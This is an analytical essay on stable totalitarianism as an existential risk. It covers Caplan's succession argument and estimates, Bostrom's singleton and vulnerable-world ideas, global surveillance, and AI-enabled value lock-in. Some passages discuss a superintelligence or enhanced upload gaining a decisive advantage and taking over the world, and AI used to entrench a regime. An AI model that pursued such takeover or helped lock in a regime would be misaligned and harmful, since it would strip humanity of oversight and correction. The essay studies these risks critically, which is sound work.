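According to *The totalitarian threat*, totalitarian governments killed more than 100 million civilians in the twentieth century, and they needed only a small fraction of this brutality to stay in power. Its main purpose was to turn ordinary, self-interested people into willing servants of their rulers. Most people do not want to change that much, so the rulers threatened them with harsh punishments and carried out the threats on a massive scale to make them credible. They imprisoned or murdered people who could not change, such as aristocrats in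 a workers' state. A future government that could change people with drugs or genetic engineering might achieve the same aim with much less killing.

Caplan thought the best thing about these regimes was that the main ones did not last very long.

| Regime | Harshest period | What ended or softened it |
|---|---|---|
| Soviet Union | Late 1920s to 1953 | Stalin's death |
| Nazi Germany | 1933 to 1945 | Defeat in war |
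| North Korea | 1948 to the present | Nothing so far |
| China | 1949 to 1976 | Mao's death |
| Cambodia under the Khmer Rouge | 1975 to 1979 | Defeat in war |

In excerpts published by Econlib (2005), Caplan asks whether totalitarian regimes were short-lived by nature or by accident. If totalitarianism always collapses within a few decades, it probably does not belong in a book about global catastrophes. But if the world was lucky, and future dictators could learn from past dictators' mistakes, it is among the most important dangers to prevent.

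A government that already ruled the world could not lose a foreign war. Apart from a successful revolt, the main threat to its repression would be whatever made the Soviet Union and China less harsh after Stalin and Mao died.

### Why successors soften

Neither country had a revolution at that point. Stalin's successors killed far fewer people, and Khrushchev dismantled part of Stalin's system. Deng Xiaoping let the Chinese resume fairly normal lives and began to introduce markets. Caplan explained this pattern in Econlib's *The Theory and Practice of Oligarchical Collectivism Book Club Commentary Part 6*, part of an online discussion of the forbidden book in Orwell's *Nineteen Eighty-Four*. He thinks revolutions select for bloodthirsty risk-takers who believe in the cause. Once the regime is secure, a party career attracts cautious opportunists instead, and after two generations they vastly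 outnumber the believers.

Mikhail Gorbachev is his example of such an opportunist. In Caplan's account, Gorbachev did not realize how dangerous his reforms were until only a return to mass murder could have kept him in power, and he was too squeamish for that. A reader in the same discussion suggested that dictators also cause the softening themselves by getting rid of anyone nearly as ruthless as they are, so that only milder people are left when they die.

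If this is right, a weakness of Bostrom's first route is that a government founded on religious or ethical convictions will eventually pass to people who do not hold them strongly. The repression may still continue, since an opportunist may keep enforcing a creed he does not believe if his position depends on it. But he has less reason to do so when enforcement becomes expensive or dangerous.

The evidence is thin, though, because there have been so few successions. Caplan himself calls China "amazingly lucky" to have got Deng instead of a second Maoist fanatic, and speculates that Deng lost his faith after Red Guards crippled his son. If so, the outcome in China depended heavily on one man's experience, which makes it weaker evidence for a general rule about second generations.

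North Korea is harder for Caplan to explain. He expects hereditary dictators to be the mildest, because they did not have to fight their way to the top. He also expects them to be the most likely to give up power peacefully, but the Kim family has ruled North Korea for three generations. In a later interview with the Utilitarian Podcast, Caplan said that the regime had nearly perfected the design of tyranny, and gave an 80% chance that Kim Jong Un would rule until his death.

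A simple calculation, not Caplan's, shows why succession matters so much to whether a regime can last a thousand years. Suppose each new leader has the same chance of being a reformer who dismantles the system, and nothing else can end it. With a new leader every 20 years, the regime must survive 50 successions. If its leaders lived much longer and each ruled for 200 years, it would have to survive only five.

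| Chance that a new leader is a reformer | Regime's chance of lasting 1,000 years, with a new leader every 20 years | The same, with a new leader every 200 years |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | 0.5% | 59% |
| 5% | 8% | 77% |
| 1% | 61% | 95% |

A regime could therefore greatly improve its chances of lasting by choosing successors more carefully or by needing fewer of them. But if each succession carried the same chance of reform, however small, reform would eventually end the regime. With a 1% chance of reform at each succession and 200-year reigns, the regime would have only a 0.7% chance of lasting 100,000 years. To be permanent, it would have to keep reducing the chance of reform towards zero or do without successors.

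A repressive world government might cause an existential catastrophe even if it doesn't last forever. Ord argues that it would if it destroyed almost all of humanity's potential. If the regime lasts until some natural disaster kills everyone, or leaves people much less able to recover, it is an existential catastrophe. If it collapses after a thousand years and people then have as good a chance of fulfilling their potential as before, Ord would call it a dark age.

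### The influence of freer countries

Caplan thinks successors lost their nerve partly because they could see how much better people lived elsewhere. Soviet officials who travelled or read foreign newspapers knew that capitalist countries were richer, whatever their ideology had predicted. This gave them a reason to doubt the system and an example of what could replace it.

A regime can try to keep such knowledge out. In Orwell's novel, the average citizen of Oceania never meets a foreigner, except prisoners of war, and is forbidden to learn foreign languages. If he could talk with foreigners, he would discover that they are much like him and that most of what he has heard about them is false.

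Caplan argues that a state with freer rivals cannot completely cut its people off from the outside world without endangering itself. If its scientists, generals and future leaders know nothing about the outside world, it will fall behind in technology and may lose a war. If they do know about it, some will lose faith in the regime, and one of those may end up in charge. He calls this the totalitarian dilemma.

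North Korea seems to have escaped the dilemma for now. It isolates most of its people and remains very poor, but its nuclear weapons deter stronger countries from attacking. Caplan said in the podcast interview that the arsenal might make the regime nearly immortal. That is bad for North Koreans, but it does not give the regime a way to conquer the world. The regime would need a strong economy for that, and its isolation has prevented one.

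A single world government would not face the dilemma. It would have no foreign armies to fear, so it could let its science stagnate, and its officials would have no freer country to admire. The same might be true if several governments, all totalitarian, divided the world. Orwell imagined three such states, permanently at war, in *Nineteen Eighty-Four*, and Caplan acknowledges that the novel inspired much of his argument. But each of the three would always be tempted to get ahead by giving its scientists a little more freedom, so this arrangement looks less stable than a single government.

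Herb Kahler, who commented on the 2005 excerpts, argued the opposite. Despots usually justify extraordinary powers by pointing to a foreign enemy, and a would-be world dictator would not have one. Kahler thought a democratic world federation with a good constitution could therefore resist a despot better than a country can. The point has some merit, but dictators can also find enemies at home. Stalin had many loyal communists shot as spies and saboteurs, and a world government could invent conspiracies just as easily.

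### Technologies that would help a regime last

Caplan wrote that the great technological danger is "anything that helps solve the problem of succession". The simplest solution is a ruler who doesn't die. 80,000 Hours, a careers advice organisation, cites examples from MacAskill of rulers who tried to achieve this. Several Chinese emperors took elixirs of immortality, some of which were probably poisonous. Kim Il-Sung, the founder of North Korea, paid for longevity research and received blood transfusions from young people. Nursultan Nazarbayev of Kazakhstan spent millions from the state budget on life extension research that reportedly produced only a yogurt drink. None of these attempts worked, but if a breakthrough in life extension came, it would be available to dictators as well as everybody else.

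A party could also make sure its future leaders are believers. In passages from the chapter that Econlib reprinted, Caplan notes that political outlook is partly genetic. A fairly moderate regime might use genetic tests to keep people inclined to individualism and critical thinking out of the party. A more ambitious one might breed loyal citizens in test tubes and raise them in state orphanages. He thought a secret sceptic would soon have almost no chance of reaching the top.

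That seems too confident, because genes only partly explain people's politics, so a party that chose its members by their DNA would still admit some sceptics. But it would not need to exclude all of them. In the table above, lowering the chance of a reformer from 10% to 1% raises the regime's chance of lasting a thousand years from 0.5% to 61%, without any increase in lifespan. The tests would probably also make the party duller and less inventive, which would seriously handicap a country with rivals but not a world government.

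Reliable lie detection could serve the same purpose more directly. A party could ask candidates whether they believed in its ideology and know whether they were telling the truth, instead of guessing from their genes. 80,000 Hours expects that machine learning or brain imaging may soon make lie detection much better. It adds that a dictator might avoid succession altogether by leaving an AI in charge.

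Surveillance could prevent revolts, which the succession argument doesn't address. If the police can track everyone's movements and read their messages, people who want to overthrow the government may be unable to organize. Caplan considers the Thought Police in Orwell's novel implausibly efficient, since they arrest hardly anyone who is loyal, while real totalitarian states persecuted great numbers of their own supporters. But he warns against assuming that such states are bad at everything. Communist governments produced poor consumer goods because they cared little about them, but they often had excellent armies, border guards and secret police.

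Technology can also help the opposition. Ord points to the internet and encrypted messages, and thinks the balance might shift in favour of freedom. This depends partly on who controls the networks. Encryption protects rebels' messages only if they can get devices that the government hasn't tampered with, and under a world government they would have no foreign supplier.

### How the world could come under one government

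Caplan saw movement towards world government as the great political danger. He described fascism and communism as movements whose followers believed that only great sacrifices could avert a grave threat to the world. He warned that fear of climate change, engineered diseases or some other global threat might lead countries to unite in the same spirit, and that a totalitarian party could then take over the government they had formed.

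Capturing an existing world government is much easier than conquering the world first. The Nazis gained most of their power similarly, by taking over Germany from within. Conquerors have never come close to controlling the whole world. According to 80,000 Hours, the Mongols ruled about 30% of the world's people and the British Empire about 25%. In the mid-1980s about a third of the world's people lived under communist governments, but those governments did not act together, and the Soviet Union and China had fought on their border in 1969.

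Caplan does not expect countries to unite peacefully. In the podcast interview, he said it would probably take a third world war, and perhaps a fourth and fifth, to bring in the countries that refuse to cooperate on much smaller matters today. He noted that there are more countries now than fifty years ago, and that the United Nations achieves little because it includes almost everyone. A sudden technological lead could change this, since a country with far better weapons than any other might not have to fight a long war.

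### Caplan's estimate of 5%

Caplan put the chance that a world totalitarian government will emerge in the next thousand years, and then last for at least another thousand, at 5%. He called the number a guess, and also gave some estimates that depend on how politics and technology develop:

| If this happens | Caplan's estimate |
|---|---|
| The number of independent countries does not decrease | 0.1% |
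| Genetic screening for personality becomes cheap and accurate, and parents remain free to decide how to use it | 3% |
| The same screening becomes available, and governments regulate it extensively | 10% |
| The number of independent countries falls to one | 25% |

The number of countries matters far more in these estimates than genetic technology does. Caplan thought a lasting tyranny was unlikely even if the number of countries fell to one, giving it a 25% chance in that case and 5% overall. A world government more or less requires that fall, so his figures imply about a one-in-five chance that it will happen within a thousand years.

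A 5% risk over a thousand years means a much smaller risk per century. If the chance p that such a regime arises is the same in every century, then (1 − p)^10 = 0.95, so p = 1 − 0.95^(1/10), or about 0.5%. The chance may well not be constant, because the technologies that would make such a regime stable could arrive within decades. If half of the total risk fell in this century, the chance would be about 2.5% this century.

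In a 2008 post on Econlib, Caplan wrote that he had never lost a night's sleep over the totalitarian threat, and that no sensible person worries about a one-in-a-million risk over a lifetime. His own estimate implies a much larger risk. If the yearly risk is constant, someone with 50 years left to live has about a 1 in 400 chance of seeing the regime begin. He may expect most of the danger to come later, but his published figures do not show this.

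### The estimate from 80,000 Hours

In the 2024 version of its article, 80,000 Hours estimated the risk over roughly the next century by multiplying three probabilities. It gave a 25% chance that new technology, especially AI, will make it possible for a regime to entrench itself, a 25% chance that some leader or group will try if it is possible, and a 5% chance that they will gain a decisive advantage over their rivals and succeed if they try. The product is about 0.3%, so the article describes the risk as below 1%.

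An earlier version of the article called the risk much lower than Caplan's 5%, on the grounds that most long-lasting totalitarian regimes would not last forever. But Caplan's estimate was for a regime that lasts at least a thousand years and begins at any time within a thousand-year period. That works out to 0.5% per century, less than twice the later 80,000 Hours figure of 0.3%. At a constant 0.3% per century, the risk would add up to about 3% over a thousand years.

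This agreement is not strong evidence that either number is right. The two estimates are not fully independent, because 80,000 Hours had read Caplan, and they do not describe quite the same event. The article counts a government that entrenches itself in one large country as one way stable totalitarianism might come about, while Caplan counts only world governments. Neither estimate is specifically about Bostrom's shriek, because both would include a regime that stops technological progress, which he would call a crunch. Caplan's estimate would also include a regime that collapses after a thousand years and lets humanity recover.

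Moderate changes in the three factors also change the result a lot. Doubling each factor gives 2.5% and halving each gives 0.04%, so two people whose estimates of each factor differ fourfold can end up 64 times apart. The first factor now looks low, given how fast AI has advanced since 2024. Raising it alone to 75% would bring the total to about 0.9%.

80,000 Hours explains its third factor partly by saying that the rest of the world would resist. That is reasonable if other countries notice in time, but their resistance would make little difference if a superintelligence arose as suddenly as in Bostrom's second route. Someone who thinks such a sudden rise is likely should use a number much higher than 5%, while someone who thinks it nearly impossible might use a lower one.

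History is little help in choosing between them. About half of the world's countries are autocracies, according to figures the article cites from the research institute V-Dem, so there will probably be candidates to form a repressive world government for a long time. However, most autocrats are not totalitarian, and no country has ever governed the world. The past is also a poor guide to how long a totalitarian regime could last, because such regimes are a modern invention, none has yet reached its hundredth year, and future ones could have technologies that their predecessors lacked.

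## The singleton: one concept for good and bad world orders

Neither an enhanced upload that had taken over the world nor a global dictatorship would have a rival, so either would be hard to remove. Each would be a singleton, a world order with only one decision-maker at the highest level. Bostrom classed both scenarios as shrieks, but he introduced the idea of a singleton in 2002 as a possible remedy for the whimper in which competition gradually eliminates what people value.

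### How competition could leave nobody to enjoy the future

Bostrom set out his argument for a singleton in eleven steps and described it as a suggestive narrative, not a rigorous proof. *The Future of Human Evolution* (Bostrom, 2004) contains the full version. In it, he argued against what he called the Panglossian view, that evolution will keep producing better things because it has already turned simple replicators into conscious, civilized beings. He objected that this success may have been luck, since we would find ourselves on a planet where life succeeded even if it nearly always fails elsewhere. He also objected that consciousness and play may have spread because they helped our ancestors, and they may not help our successors.

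His main example was the Mindless Outsourcers. People upload and copy themselves, and researchers learn to separate minds into modules that can work with modules from other minds. An upload no longer needs to know arithmetic, because it can buy time on a company's arithmetic module. Later it hires modules to put its thoughts into words, scan its goals and run its personal life. Some uploads prefer to do their own thinking, as some people prefer to knit their own cardigans, but they are gradually outcompeted by those that don't. Eventually there may be only modules trading with one another, in arrangements that no longer resemble a person.

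Such a society could be immensely rich and clever but contain nobody conscious. Bostrom would not mind machines replacing biological humans, as long as the machines had experiences that mattered. He compares these arrangements to corporations, which make complicated decisions but can be dissolved without anyone worrying about their feelings.

Whether this could happen depends on how efficient human-like minds are. Language, arithmetic and decision-making may have to fit together so closely that the most efficient working unit is about as complex as a human mind. Outsourcing would then stop early. Bostrom accepts this possibility but sees no reason to be confident of it. Unlike a brain, software can copy its parts and exchange large amounts of data with parts of other programs.

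In a milder version, All-Work-And-No-Fun, the minds stay conscious but spend all their time on drab, repetitive work. Hanson's successful uploads, who keep only the leisure that makes them more productive, come close to this.

Sotala (2012), in *Technology will destroy human nature*, compares competition among AIs to Spiegelman's monsters. In the 1960s the biologist Sol Spiegelman gave a virus's RNA everything it needed to copy itself in a test tube. Much shorter strands, which had lost most of the virus's genes but copied themselves faster, soon took over. Sotala thinks that AIs that don't have to respect human life and property might likewise outcompete AIs that want to protect people.

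People dance, write poetry and do many other things that are not productive in any narrow sense, and evolution has not eliminated these activities. One explanation is that they are displays that prove someone's health or cleverness, because they use up time and energy that others could not spare. If future minds also need to impress each other, play might survive. Bostrom has three doubts about this. Many displays in nature serve to attract mates, and uploads would not reproduce sexually. Auditors might inspect a mind directly, much as a lender reads bank statements instead of looking at the borrower's watch. And some displays are worthless in themselves, such as the ceremonies at which Kwakiutl chiefs publicly destroyed their wealth.

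### Why local protection would fail

Suppose two countries start equally rich. One reinvests everything it can and grows by 10% a year, while the other spends more on art and play and grows by 9%. After 100 years the second country has 29% of their combined wealth, and after 500 years about 1%. If both economies grew proportionally faster, so that the first doubled every month, the second country's share would fall to about 1% in less than six years.

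The playful country in this example never gets poorer. If it can defend its property, its people may live well forever while owning a share of the world that shrinks toward zero. Bostrom thinks this could still be a disaster, because the other country would use up resources that might have supported many more lives worth living. He also doubts that the weaker country could defend its property indefinitely.

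A government over both countries could keep their shares equal by moving 0.5% of the faster one's wealth to the slower one each year. But a third country outside that government's reach would pay nothing and outgrow them both. The central step in Bostrom's argument is that a local power that protects play makes itself less competitive, so competition among powers selects against those that protect it. Only an authority without outside competitors could sustain the policy.

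He considered other solutions and rejected them. Careful copying could prevent random errors in an upload's code, but new types would still arise when uploads learned, grew or combined modules. To prevent that, a society would have to ban all experimentation. It would also have to do something about people alive today who would happily give up leisure to make more copies of themselves. He also did not trust the market to protect play. A million people might all want playful beings to exist in the distant future, but each might contribute nothing, knowing that one person's contribution makes almost no difference.

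Bostrom's argument applies only if unguided evolution leads to these outcomes, and he says there is no strong reason to think either that it does or that it doesn't. He makes a good case that, if it does, a small country could not hold out alone.

He is less convincing on how a singleton would stay committed to what people value. He distrusts the market partly because people's preferences may drift over very long periods, but the same drift could affect a singleton's officials. For a civilization spread across space, he suggests giving all colonists a fundamental desire to obey the singleton's basic laws and to pass that desire on to their descendants, which a tyrant would also want to do.

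### Two defining powers

Bostrom explained the concept in a short note in 2005. In *What is a Singleton?*, Bostrom (2006) writes that a singleton has at least two powers. It can prevent any threat, internal or external, to its own existence and supremacy, and it can control the major features of its domain, including taxes and the division of territory. A government of the whole Earth would not qualify if there were independent space colonies or aliens within reach.

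His examples include a democratic world republic, a world dictatorship, a friendly superintelligent machine and a transcending upload that has taken over the world. A singleton might not look like a state. Every advanced culture might come to hold the same basic values, or a moral code that requires its followers to favour one another might spread until everyone finds it worthwhile to adopt. A superintelligence might enforce only a few background rules, so people would hardly notice it in daily life.

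All of these arrangements can solve global coordination problems, in which everyone would benefit from restraint but whoever goes first is put at a disadvantage. Bostrom's examples include harmful evolution, arms races, and a race to colonize space that would use up most of the resources there, a result he takes from a model by Hanson. He also wants to prevent a single state, elite or individual from gaining a decisive technological lead and using it against everyone else. Such a group might well form a singleton itself. Bostrom is therefore proposing a fairer singleton, set up in advance, partly to protect against an upload or dictator who would create a worse one.

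The concept's breadth is a drawback because someone can argue for a singleton with a democratic republic in mind, and the argument will apply equally well to a dictatorship that solves the same problems.

The first defining power is also awkward for a democracy, because one that let regions secede would have to tolerate threats to its own supremacy. It might still qualify as a singleton if it could stop a secession but chose not to, since Bostrom requires only the ability to prevent such threats. Its citizens would then have to trust every later government to make the same choice.

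### What the world loses under a bad singleton

When a country is badly governed, other countries can help correct it. Bostrom mentions that they may overtake it economically, invade it, take in its emigrants or develop technologies that eventually reach it. They also give its people a model for reform or revolution. Vietnam's army drove the Khmer Rouge from power in Cambodia, and Caplan thinks the sight of richer, freer countries weakened Soviet officials' faith in their system. None of this could happen under a bad singleton, and Bostrom warns that everything would depend on a single world order.

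A good singleton might keep a variety of societies within it, so that people could compare them and move between them. This would help protect it against honest mistakes, but much less against a ruler who wanted to stay in power, because that ruler could abolish the variety.

Bostrom thinks a singleton might remain stable forever if surveillance, mind control and other security technologies let it stop every internal challenge. This stability would be welcome in a democratic republic that had solved the problem of war. But people would have to decide whether to create such a government without knowing how it would behave in a thousand years.

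### The two scenarios in the 2013 classification

Bostrom later replaced the categories of bangs, crunches, shrieks and whimpers. Bostrom, in *The Future of Humanity*, sorted scenarios into extinction, recurrent collapse, plateau and posthumanity. Bostrom (2013), in *Existential Risk Prevention as Global Priority*, then defined four classes of existential risk by whether humanity reaches technological maturity, which means productivity and control over nature close to the feasible maximum:

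- Human extinction comes before technological maturity.
- Permanent stagnation leaves humanity alive but short of technological maturity.
- Flawed realization means that humanity reaches technological maturity in a way that yields only a small part of the possible value, and that nobody can feasibly put right.
- Subsequent ruination means that humanity reaches technological maturity with good prospects and later loses them for good.

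He doesn't name the upload or the repressive regime when he discusses flawed realization, but he writes in a note elsewhere in the paper that a repressive totalitarian regime might cause permanent stagnation or flawed realization. The results below come from applying his definitions to the two scenarios.

| Future | Category in 2002 | Class in 2013 |
|---|---|---|
| A world government permanently bans human enhancement | Crunch | Permanent stagnation |
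| A regime allows enhancement but halts technology far below its maximum | Shriek | Permanent stagnation |
| A regime reaches technological maturity but allows few good uses of it | Shriek | Flawed realization |
| An egoistical upload rules a technologically mature world | Shriek | Flawed realization |

The new scheme therefore splits the repressive regime into two categories, according to how far it lets technology advance. The upload is easier to place, because Bostrom counts a civilization as mature if it could quickly develop the remaining technologies, whether or not it does so. A superintelligent upload would probably meet this condition even if it cared only about its own amusement.

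The upload's world and the technologically mature regime both belong to a subclass he calls unconsummated realization, in which humanity has the technology but never puts it to good use. In the other subclass, ephemeral realization, things begin well but cannot last. His example is a mature civilization that splits into factions and can never reunite, having missed what may have been its best chance to form a singleton. Flawed realization thus includes harm that may follow from the lack of a singleton, as well as harm done by a bad one.

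### From a decisive lead to a singleton

Bostrom's singleton hypothesis is that intelligent life from Earth will eventually form a singleton. In the 2005 note he judged it more likely true than not, pointing to a long trend from bands of hunter-gatherers to chiefdoms, city-states, nations and international organizations. This trend is weak evidence that a singleton will follow, and Caplan has noted that there are more countries now than fifty years ago. Technology may make a singleton more or less likely, since better surveillance and lie detection would help a central authority but cryptography would make some kinds of centralized control harder.

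Bostrom also described a faster route, which he examined in his 2014 book *Superintelligence*. One group gains a decisive strategic advantage, a lead in artificial intelligence or nanotechnology large enough to dominate the world, and uses it to stop others from catching up. Whether a group gains this advantage depends on how quickly it improves compared with the length of its head start, as with the two uploads three months apart.

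The leader must also choose to use its advantage. Bostrom's historical example is the United States, which had a monopoly on nuclear weapons from 1945 to 1949. It could have threatened to bomb any country that started a nuclear programme, or offered to give up its bombs to a world authority with sole control of such weapons. People proposed both at the time. The American government proposed international control in 1946, but the Soviet Union rejected the plan, and the monopoly ended without a singleton.

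The example is an imperfect test, because the early American arsenal was small and may not have been enough to dominate the world, but it shows that a state with a large lead may hold back. Bostrom argued that people hold back because they tend to be satisfied with what they have instead of gambling it for more, because they are unsure of the consequences, and because a government's own officials may resist. He thought a superintelligent machine might have none of these limits, since it could seek ever more resources and would not need officials to agree.

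An upload would fall somewhere in between. It might keep a human's caution and capacity for contentment, at least before enhancement changed them, but it could do without officials. It would also know that its lead was temporary. American leaders knew the same about their nuclear lead, though many expected the Soviet Union to take much longer to build a bomb than it did.

### Whether states might unite without a conqueror

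A singleton might also emerge slowly through cooperation. In *The Time of Perils and a World System of Governance*, Jebari and Adler (2025) ask whether theories of international relations predict this. They define a world system of governance as institutions that greatly reduce the risk of war between states, have recognized authority to settle disputes, and make cooperation much easier. They find supporters of the idea in three schools of thought.

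Realists hold that states have to put their own security first because no higher authority protects them. After 1945 some realists concluded that nuclear weapons had changed this calculation, since even a small state might now destroy a large one. In 1947 James Burnham predicted that nuclear weapons would lead to either the destruction of civilization or a world empire with a monopoly on them. Daniel Deudney, a later realist, wants countries to bind themselves together without creating a world state. Under his proposal, nobody could use the most destructive weapons unless several separate authorities agreed.

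Constructivists emphasize ideas such as honour and status. Alexander Wendt, the best-known constructivist who predicts a world state, thinks it is inevitable and will probably arrive within about 200 years. He argues that people and nations want others to recognize them as equals and will sometimes give up safety to get this. Unequal arrangements are unstable because those at the bottom keep struggling against them. In his view, only a world state could guarantee recognition to everyone, so any other system will eventually break down.

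Liberals expect trade, international institutions and democracy to reinforce each other until war becomes almost impossible, as it has within the European Union. Jebari and Adler note that world trade rose from about 25% of global output in 1972 to 63% in 2022. They suggest that, if the liberals are right, such trends point to a world system within a few centuries. This extrapolation is weak because most of the rise happened before the 2008 financial crisis.

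John Mearsheimer, another realist, rejects the whole prediction. He argues that states use international institutions to pursue their own interests and will not hand over their sovereignty, and that oceans make it too hard for any one country to conquer the rest. Jebari and Adler answer that drones, satellites and cyberattacks have made distance less of an obstacle. This is a fair reply about conquest, but it doesn't show that states will unite peacefully.

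Even if the theorists are right, most of the systems they describe are looser than a singleton. A world organized like the European Union could prevent war while each member set its own taxes, so it might fail Bostrom's second condition and be unable to control competition. Wendt's world state comes much closer. He expects it to be stable because it treats everyone as an equal. If he is right about what people want, a repressive world government would face constant resistance. But he assumes that people can act on their desire for recognition, and a regime that could watch everyone or alter what they wanted might prevent the struggle he relies on.

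Jebari and Adler set these questions aside because they are concerned with extinction. They argue that a world system would make extinction less likely by reducing wars, arms races and failures to cooperate. A permanent dictatorship might also make extinction less likely, and would count as a success by that measure.

### The vulnerable world hypothesis

Bostrom's 2019 paper *The Vulnerable World Hypothesis* gave a new reason why people might need much stronger global control. It compares invention to pulling balls from an urn, with no way to put them back. Most so far have been white, meaning beneficial, or some shade of grey. A black ball would be a technology that by default destroys the civilization that invents it.

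Nuclear weapons need several kilograms of plutonium or highly enriched uranium, which are hard to make. Bostrom imagines that physicists had instead discovered how to set off a nuclear explosion with a battery, some metal and two sheets of glass. A government that learned of this could try to ban nuclear physics, but the ban would make people curious, and scientists elsewhere would rediscover the method. Sooner or later, people would use it to destroy cities.

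The hypothesis is that continued technological development will eventually make the devastation of civilization extremely likely unless the world leaves what Bostrom calls the semi-anarchic default condition. In this condition, states cannot reliably stop individuals and small groups from breaking the law, and no authority can reliably solve global problems. People's motives also vary widely, and a few people would destroy civilization even at great cost to themselves. Bostrom finds it plausible that more than one person in a million would do so, or more than 8,000 people worldwide.

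He describes four ways in which the world could be vulnerable:

- Mass destruction becomes easy for individuals, as in the example with the battery and glass.
- Powerful states have strong reasons to cause mass destruction, perhaps because whoever strikes first in a nuclear war survives almost unharmed.
- Great numbers of people have reasons to do a little damage each, and the total is devastating. Global warming would be like this if emissions were going to heat the planet by 15 or 20°C.
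- A technology that seems safe has a hidden flaw, and people destroy civilization by accident.

Reducing the number of people who want to destroy civilization would help little. Suppose that 10,000 people would use a black ball, and that the number of users needed to devastate civilization is unknown but lies between 1 and 100,000, with each tenfold range equally likely. The chance that 10,000 users are enough is then 80%. If half of them change their minds, the chance falls only to 74%. Bostrom estimates a similarly small reduction, of 5% or 10%.

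He concludes that a general ability to protect a vulnerable world would require both extremely effective policing within countries and strong government above them. Policing could stop a person with a homemade bomb but would not stop a state from starting a war.

To show how far the policing might go, Bostrom describes a "High-tech Panopticon" in which everyone wears a "freedom tag", a device with cameras and microphones, around the neck. AI analyzes the recordings and alerts a human officer to anything suspicious, and the officer can question the wearer or send the police. Software blurs intimate body parts, and other monitors watch the officers. He calculates that if the system cost $140 per person per year, it could cover the whole world for less than 1% of global output.

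### The risk in the remedy

Bostrom does not recommend building this system. He leaves open whether the hypothesis is true, though he thinks it would be unreasonable to be confident that it is false. He says almost nothing about the disadvantages of global surveillance because he considers them well known, and he warns readers not to infer that they are minor. He had already written in 2013 that, without adequate safeguards, coordination strong enough to monitor the whole world would itself create very significant existential risks, including that of a repressive totalitarian regime.

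Whether global policing reduces existential risk depends on how bad the black ball would be. Bostrom counts as devastation either the death of 15% of the world's people or a fall of more than half in global output that lasts over a decade. Humanity could recover from either, so by his definition neither need be an existential catastrophe. In an invented example, global policing lowers the risk of a disaster from 20% to 2% but adds a 5% risk of permanent tyranny. If the disaster would kill everyone, policing reduces the total existential risk from 20% to about 7%. If humanity would recover from the disaster, policing raises the existential risk from almost nothing to 5%. Someone might still choose policing to save more than a billion lives, but not to protect humanity's long-term potential.

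Caplan worries that fear of a global threat could drive countries to unite, and a black ball would be such a threat. He estimates that a lasting tyranny is far more likely if the number of countries falls to one. His estimates are guesses, and they do not count the disasters that a world government might prevent. But if they are even roughly right, a country should want strong evidence of a black ball before it gives up its independence.

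Surveillance might also create some of the enemies it is meant to catch. The astronomer Ćirković argues in *Metatechnological mapping and the Ye Wenjie effect* that totalitarianism drives some people to want civilization destroyed. He names the effect after a character in Liu Cixin's novel *The Three-Body Problem*, who sees Red Guards beat her father to death and later invites aliens to invade Earth. If surveillance increases repression, and repression produces more people like her, governments may respond with still more surveillance.

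A novel is not evidence of how common this is. Aum Shinrikyo, a cult that sought weapons of mass destruction, grew in democratic Japan. The net effect would also depend on what share of attacks the police stopped. If surveillance made ten times as many people attempt an attack, successful attacks would fall to a tenth of their previous number if 99% were stopped, but would double if only 80% were.

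Ćirković would rather map how technologies depend on one another, so that the dangerous ones can be found early and avoided. Some of this seems worthwhile in any case, but attackers could also use a good map to find those technologies. The physicists in Bostrom's example have the same problem, since they cannot explain why their discovery must stay secret without spreading it.

Hanson (2018), in *Vulnerable world hypothesis*, doubts that technology is making the world steadily more vulnerable, and stresses the drawbacks of relying too heavily on governance. This doubt is hard to weigh, because the white and grey balls drawn so far reveal little about what remains in the urn. If no black ball is coming, people who built a global surveillance state would have risked tyranny for nothing.

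Narrower controls could avoid part of the dilemma. Bostrom himself suggests that a few closely monitored companies could supply synthetic DNA, so that fewer people could make a dangerous virus. Deudney's plan would put the worst weapons under several authorities, none of which could use them alone. Neither measure needs an agency that can defeat every challenge to its supremacy. But neither would stop a weapon that anyone could make from household materials, or let the world control competition, which is what Bostrom wanted a singleton for in 2002.

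## Using AI to hold a regime's values fixed

In 2002 Bostrom simply supposed that a repressive world government "is stable". He mentioned surveillance and mind control in a related scenario, in which a government halts technology, but did not explain how the people running them would stay loyal for thousands of years.

Later writers suggested that AI could hold a regime's values fixed. They call the result lock-in, which means that a set of values or institutions keeps control for a very long time and nobody can displace it. Holden Karnofsky had argued that AI could make this the most important century in history, partly because it could lock in whatever values prevailed. In *Weak point in "most important century"*, he conceded that his case for lock-in was "pretty hand-wavy" and had no in-depth technical report behind it, only some informal notes by the physicist Jess Riedel.

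Lukas Finnveden, Riedel and Carl Shulman then wrote such a report, Forethought's *AGI and Lock-in*. They argue that AGI would let people build an institution that pursues almost any chosen values for millions of years, and plausibly trillions. By AGI they mean AI that can do every task at least as well and as cheaply as any particular human. They assume that AGI's builders have had enough time to learn how to give it the goals they intend, and that a large majority of the world's economic and military powers back the institution. They say little about how likely lock-in is.

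### Storing goals in a mind

Written texts preserve values badly. Finnveden, Riedel and Shulman point out that we can't tell what the Bible's writers would have thought about a new technology, because they did not record enough of their views. A future ruler could spend months discussing difficult cases with an AI until it understood exactly what he wanted, and then store the AI. An emulation of his brain would hold even more detail, but the three researchers expect AGI to arrive first.

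A regime that stores an AI with its founders' values can consult it on questions that nobody anticipated. Suppose a religious movement governs the world, and its officials must decide whether a digital copy of a dead priest may lead prayers. They can start a fresh copy of the founders' AI, which has had no experiences that could have changed its values, and ask it for a ruling. *Persistent Path-Dependence* (MacAskill, Forethought, 2025) compares this to summoning the ghosts of Madison and Hamilton to interpret the US Constitution.

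Whoever briefs the fresh copy could still influence its answer. The 2022 report therefore suggests starting many copies, giving each the evidence in a different order, and letting them argue. If the verdict depends on the order, the institution knows it has a problem. An AI that knows little about a case could also question one that knows a lot. But the report acknowledges that a short summary can easily make a good decision sound terrible, so the less informed AI would need a very high bar for overruling the other.

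### Copying and error correction

Computers sometimes corrupt the data they store, but keeping extra copies can fix this cheaply. In the online discussion of the Forethought report, a reader named Trammell asked how much extra storage it would take to keep a petabyte (a million gigabytes) intact for a billion years. Finnveden started from an error rate for ordinary computer memory of about 1.5 per 100 billion bits per day. He assumed the computer keeps several copies of each bit and resets them all to the majority value once a day.

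| Copies of each bit | Result after a billion years |
|---|---|
| 1 | Each bit has only a 0.4% chance of surviving unchanged |
| 3 | A million or more errors in the petabyte |
| 5 | A 99.99% chance that the petabyte has no errors |

Finnveden would keep the whole system in five places to protect against earthquakes and accidental deletion, which would take 25 times the original storage in total. Trammell wondered whether a civilization that spent 96% of its storage on backups would fall behind its competitors. Finnveden replied that only a few crucial files would need this much protection, such as the minds of the top decision-makers.

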